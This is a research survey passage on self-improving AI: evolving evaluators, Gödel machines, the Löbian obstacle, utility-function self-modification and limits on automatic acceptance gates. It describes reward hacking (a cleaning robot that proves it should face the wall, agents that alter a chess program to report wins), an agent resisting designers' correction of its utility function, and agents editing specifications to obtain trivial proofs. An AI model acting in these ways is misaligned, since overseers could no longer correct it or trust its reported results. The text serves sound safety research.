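Suppose η is 3 points, so each estimate can be off by at most 3. The old evaluator might have a true score of 80% and an estimate of 77%, while a challenger has a true score of 75% and an estimate of 78%. The challenger wins although it is 5 points worse. With both estimates off by the full 3 points, a winning challenger could be at most 6 points worse. If every evaluator grades the entire anchor, η is zero and each replacement must raise Q. Otherwise, the bound covers one replacement at a time, and small losses can add up if the estimates change between epochs.

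### Results in coding, paper writing and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared this design with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | Software tests, 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% | Software tests, 166 tasks |
| Writing research papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
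| Writing olympiad proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders, 20 problems |

The coding results have the most reliable final test but the smallest differences. On DeepSWE, scores of 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 of 28 tasks. On Polyglot, the lead is three tasks out of 166.

It's also doubtful that better code reviews produced the lead on DeepSWE. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times, but the best coding agent appeared after only three replacements. The reviewers until then accepted nearly every patch, including most of those that failed tests. Only the last reviewer was selective, accepting 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones. The coding agent may have benefited more from shared code, since 83% of the accepted code changes either changed both the coder and the reviewer or affected code they shared.

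A fixed reviewer of papers soon stopped being useful. In one experiment, it came to accept all 75 of the writing agent's papers, so it could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. Replacing the reviewer restored the pressure to improve. The resulting writer did better with all four reviewers on the final panel, one of which had evolved in the same search.

No human expert read these papers. Zhou found that training against one judge can produce mistakes that also convince judges from other model families. Higher acceptance by four AI reviewers could therefore mean that the papers were better, more convincing, or both.

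The proof results are weaker. With a similar amount of search, the two methods scored the same, and the new one scored higher only in a longer search. Without the grader that evolved alongside the proof writer, its score falls to 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.08 for a hand-designed system. With only 20 problems, differences of this size could be due to chance.

### When the anchor doesn't cover the goal

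The bound applies to an evaluator's score on the anchor, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the anchor can't reveal. For paper reviewing, the anchor was a set of human-written papers and the decisions to accept or reject them. The fixed-evaluator search produced a reviewer that matched 88% of the decisions in a separate set of such papers. But the loop needed it to judge AI-written papers, and it accepted those 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

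Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective was

½ × accuracy on good anchor papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad anchor papers + ¼ × share of collected papers rejected

The search then chose a reviewer that accepted about 30% of both human-written and AI-written papers. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. It was now too strict, since half of those papers were labelled as deserving acceptance. The equal acceptance rates also don't show that it judged the AI-written papers correctly, because nobody had established how many were good. The objective treats every collected AI-written paper as bad, so a reviewer loses points for accepting a good one.

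This change also weakens the guarantee. The collection of papers is different after each replacement, so the objective changes as well. The bound becomes

Q′(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η − δ

where Q′ is the new objective and δ is the most that the change of objective can alter any evaluator's score.

An anchor can also be too small. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how a judge tuned on ten examples came to fit those ten but not human judgement in general. A larger anchor makes this less likely, but even a large and accurate one limits what the loop can learn. If a reviewer became better at judging papers than the people whose decisions make up the anchor, it would lose points every time it correctly disagreed with them, and the search would select a reviewer that repeated their mistakes.

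## Accepting only changes that are proved to help

Test scores, votes and the opinions of other models are all estimates, and a loop that uses an estimate to select changes also selects for errors in that estimate. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

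The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements that it takes as given. They describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial software, including the proof searcher
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, with probabilities if necessary
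- what each instruction costs and which inputs count as rewards
- the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The searcher builds proofs with a few fixed instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of logic to earlier lines. None of them can add an incorrect line. Before the machine accepts a rewrite, it needs a proof of this statement for some time t:

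utility of switching to the new program at t > utility of continuing the current program at t

Once it has the proof, it checks that there is still time to switch by t and then hands control to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

### Why an accepted rewrite is globally optimal

Continuing the current program means continuing to search, so the value of continuing includes the value of whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose rewrite A would earn 100 units of reward over the machine's remaining life, but if the machine waited, it would find rewrite B and earn 120, even after the delay. Switching to A is then worse than continuing, so the machine can't prove from true axioms that switching is better. It accepts A only if waiting for a later rewrite wouldn't earn more.

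This also deals with short-sighted selection. The utility covers the machine's whole future, so a change whose only benefit is making later changes more effective gets full credit for that benefit if the machine can prove it.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but only relative to the axioms, the available resources and the searcher the machine started with. A better program may exist that this searcher would never find. His theorem assumes the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't contradict one another. For the result to hold in the real world, they must also be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the world incorrectly.

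Within those limits, proof removes two problems that other loops have. A candidate can't win through a lucky score, so the machine doesn't need the statistical corrections used for reused benchmarks. A rule like EURISKO's H59 also couldn't advance by adding its name to a record of past successes, since such a record doesn't prove anything about future reward. But any mistake in the utility function or in the description of the world carries over into the proof.

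### A proved improvement that serves the wrong goal

Suppose a cleaning robot has 600 minutes left to run. Its owner wants a clean floor, but its utility function counts the minutes in which its camera sees no dirt. The current program earns 0.7 per minute on average. Installing a new program takes one minute, which earns nothing. The axioms correctly state that the camera sees no dirt when it faces the wall, and the floor gets dirty again as soon as the robot stops cleaning.

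| Option | Expected reward | Minutes with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Face the wall from now on | 599 | 0 |
| Install a program that keeps the floor clean 90% of the time | 539 | 539 |
| Search for 10 more minutes, then face the wall | 596 | 7 |
| Keep the current program | 420 | 420 |

If the robot waits even one minute, it earns 0.7 in that minute, nothing while it installs a program, and at most 598 afterwards. The total is at most 598.7, which is less than 599. Every step of this proof is valid, and it leads the robot to stop cleaning.

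Schmidhuber mentions a similar case where a machine gets the most reward by repeating one "pleasure center-activating action" forever. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A false axiom can do as much harm as a bad utility function. If the robot's reward really depended on a clean floor, but its axioms said that water doesn't damage wood, it might prove that it should flood the room.

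### Why useful changes are hard to prove

A proof doesn't have to calculate either utility, only show which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install. Most of the changes that helped coding agents are much harder to prove useful. To prove that a new file-editing tool will help, a machine would need axioms about how a language model responds to the tool and what tasks people will bring. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, uses test scores instead of proofs.

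Finding a proof can also take far too long. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs and divides its time among them according to probabilities assigned in advance. If one of them would finish in f steps, the search takes up to about f divided by that program's probability. With 16 possible instructions, a program of 25 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will improve its searcher early on, but the machine has to use the slow initial searcher to find the proof for that improvement.

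Some real improvements cannot be proved. Moser and colleagues show this by scoring a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. To prove that an update is better, the machine has to prove that the current program scores 0, which may mean proving that the program runs forever. No fixed set of sound axioms can prove this for every program that does run forever. A loop that accepts only proved changes therefore misses infinitely many improvements.

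### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

A machine that rewrites itself will often have reason to keep its rule of acting only on proofs. In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that this is surprisingly hard to justify. The paper concerns agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles.

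Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse an agent with a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only if there is a proof, in a formal system T, that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. The agent is considering a successor of the same design:

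1. The successor will depart from its default only when T proves that the new action is at least as good.
2. To trust the successor, the agent needs to know that what T proves is true.
3. The agent also reasons in T, so T has to prove this about itself.
4. In particular, T has to prove that if it can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. This amounts to proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

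Löb's theorem is stronger. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T proves φ. A system that proved all its own proofs trustworthy would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, can prevent an agent from approving even an obviously safe rewrite.

Giving the agent an axiom that its successors' proofs are trustworthy makes things worse. Suppose the agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

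They argue that Gödel machines have both this obstacle and a related one. To prove that switching beats waiting, the machine has to put an upper limit on what waiting could achieve. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the waiting machine might "prove" any rewrite acceptable and happen to adopt the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it may be unable to show that any rewrite is strictly better than waiting. The cleaning robot avoids the problem because no program could earn more than 598.7 after waiting. This suggests that a change that pushes the reward to its maximum may be easier to prove than a real improvement.

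Most ways around the obstacle give something up. An agent can start with a strong system, T₇, that proves the weaker T₆ trustworthy, and so on down to T₀, but then it can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of systems, each trusting the next, though only for statements of a restricted form. One such statement is that, up to any given time, the system has not destroyed the world. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a way for the logic of HOL4, a proof-checking program, to reason about its own proofs. Their version for systems that replace themselves assumes an infinite hierarchy of "large cardinals", very strong axioms about infinite sets.

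*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adds a formal notion of what is "assertible" to arithmetic, so that an agent can act on what is assertible instead of retrieving its successor's proof and checking every line. That proof might be astronomically long, even when there is a short proof that it exists.

Other approaches use probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents one by Paul Christiano, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that some expected-utility maximisers never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The simplest proof assumes that only outward behaviour affects utility and that the agent chooses its whole future policy at once, so it never has to trust a later decision.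 For an agent that makes one decision at a time, the proof also needs an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable", which is in effect that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

Recent work tends to require less than full trust in a successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists an open problem about limited resources: if T has a proof of k symbols that a statement's provability implies its truth, how long can the shortest proof of the statement itself be? A good answer would show when Löb's theorem matters to an agent that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

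### When an agent keeps its utility function

An agent that rewrites itself might also change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1, the highest possible value. Whether the agent submits that command depends on how it values the future.

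Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per move on average and each move counts 90% as much as the one before. Honest play is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the agent changes its utility function as it makes its next move, it will stop trying and earn nothing after that move.

| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the function | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
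| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current function, taking changes in its behaviour into account | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because its later self would play badly by its present standards.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain in value will keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues go further, proving that no matter how a realistic agent breaks ties, every change it actually makes leaves it acting optimally by its original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, which a real system would have to learn.

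A Gödel machine is realistic in this sense, because it can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. This requirement protects bad goals as much as good ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. Their theorem also doesn't stop an agent from keeping its utility function and tampering with its inputs, as the cleaning robot did when it turned the camera, or as an agent could do by altering the chess program so that it reports wins.

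### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Moser and colleagues study what any automatic acceptance rule can guarantee, whether it relies on proofs or tests. Their gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and must always stop with a decision. A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that isn't better than the current program, and complete if it never rejects one that is. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

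Take a current program that outputs 0, when the goal is to output 1. A candidate can contain a copy of the gate and a description of itself, and do this:

```
if gate(p, q) accepts:
    output 0        # no better than p
else:
    output 1        # a real improvement
```

If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a useless change, and if it rejects q, it has missed an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program such as q can refer to its own description.

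Requiring the gate only to find one good candidate in a list doesn't help, because the program that generates the list can use the same trick. Random decisions don't help either. If a randomized gate always reached a decision and was wrong at most a third of the time, another program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority decision. That program would be a non-random gate that is always right, which the theorems rule out. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about a hidden gate from its decisions. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

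These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the one about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classical limit on what programs can decide about other programs. The results don't show that self-improvement is impossible or that real proposers produce such candidates. A gate can also be sound without being complete, for example by rejecting everything, or complete without being sound, by accepting everything. A gate that demands proofs is sound and still allows some progress.

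Both guarantees become possible if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and counts only what a candidate achieves within T steps. The gate can then run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the current program, if there is one. The trick fails because the gate takes more than T steps to run, so a candidate that runs the gate can't finish in time.

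The same holds for an agent that interacts with an environment, but checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. With ten possible observations at each step, an agent that acts for 20 steps could have any of 10²⁰ histories.

The recovered guarantee applies only to the score within the time limit. In the earlier example with six tasks, such a gate would have let through every harmful update. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would have exposed the damage. It is still not known how fast drift can grow when a proposer adapts to the retesting schedule.

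### Proof checkers as evaluators

A full Gödel machine needs a proof about its entire future, but proofs are already a practical way to check narrower claims. In mathematics, language models write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. The model doesn't need to be reliable, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. In software, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert have machine-checked proofs that important parts of their code meet a formal specification.

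A self-improvement loop could use proof in a limited way by requiring proof that each rewritten function returns the same results as the old one. That would have blocked the bugs that EURISKO introduced by swapping one equality test for another in its own code. The loop would still have to measure whether the new code was faster.

What the checker can't judge is whether the formal statement says what someone meant. GenProg's broken sorting program, which always returned an empty list, would pass a proof checker if the specification were only:

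for every list x, f(x) is in order

The specification also has to require f(x) to contain exactly the same items as x. Mathematical statements can go wrong in equally small ways. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement written without accounting for this may be provable for a trivial reason. An agent that can edit the statement, or add the desired result as an axiom, can get a trivial proof even if the original statement was correct. Someone outside the loop therefore has to lock the statement and the permitted axioms before the search begins.

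Moser and colleagues provide Lean proofs of their two impossibility theorems and of the guarantee for bounded search. The proofs establish that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but readers still have to decide whether a program with a single numerical score is a fair model of a coding agent. CompCert's proof has a similar limit. It guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the C code allows, so the compiler will reproduce any mistake in that code.
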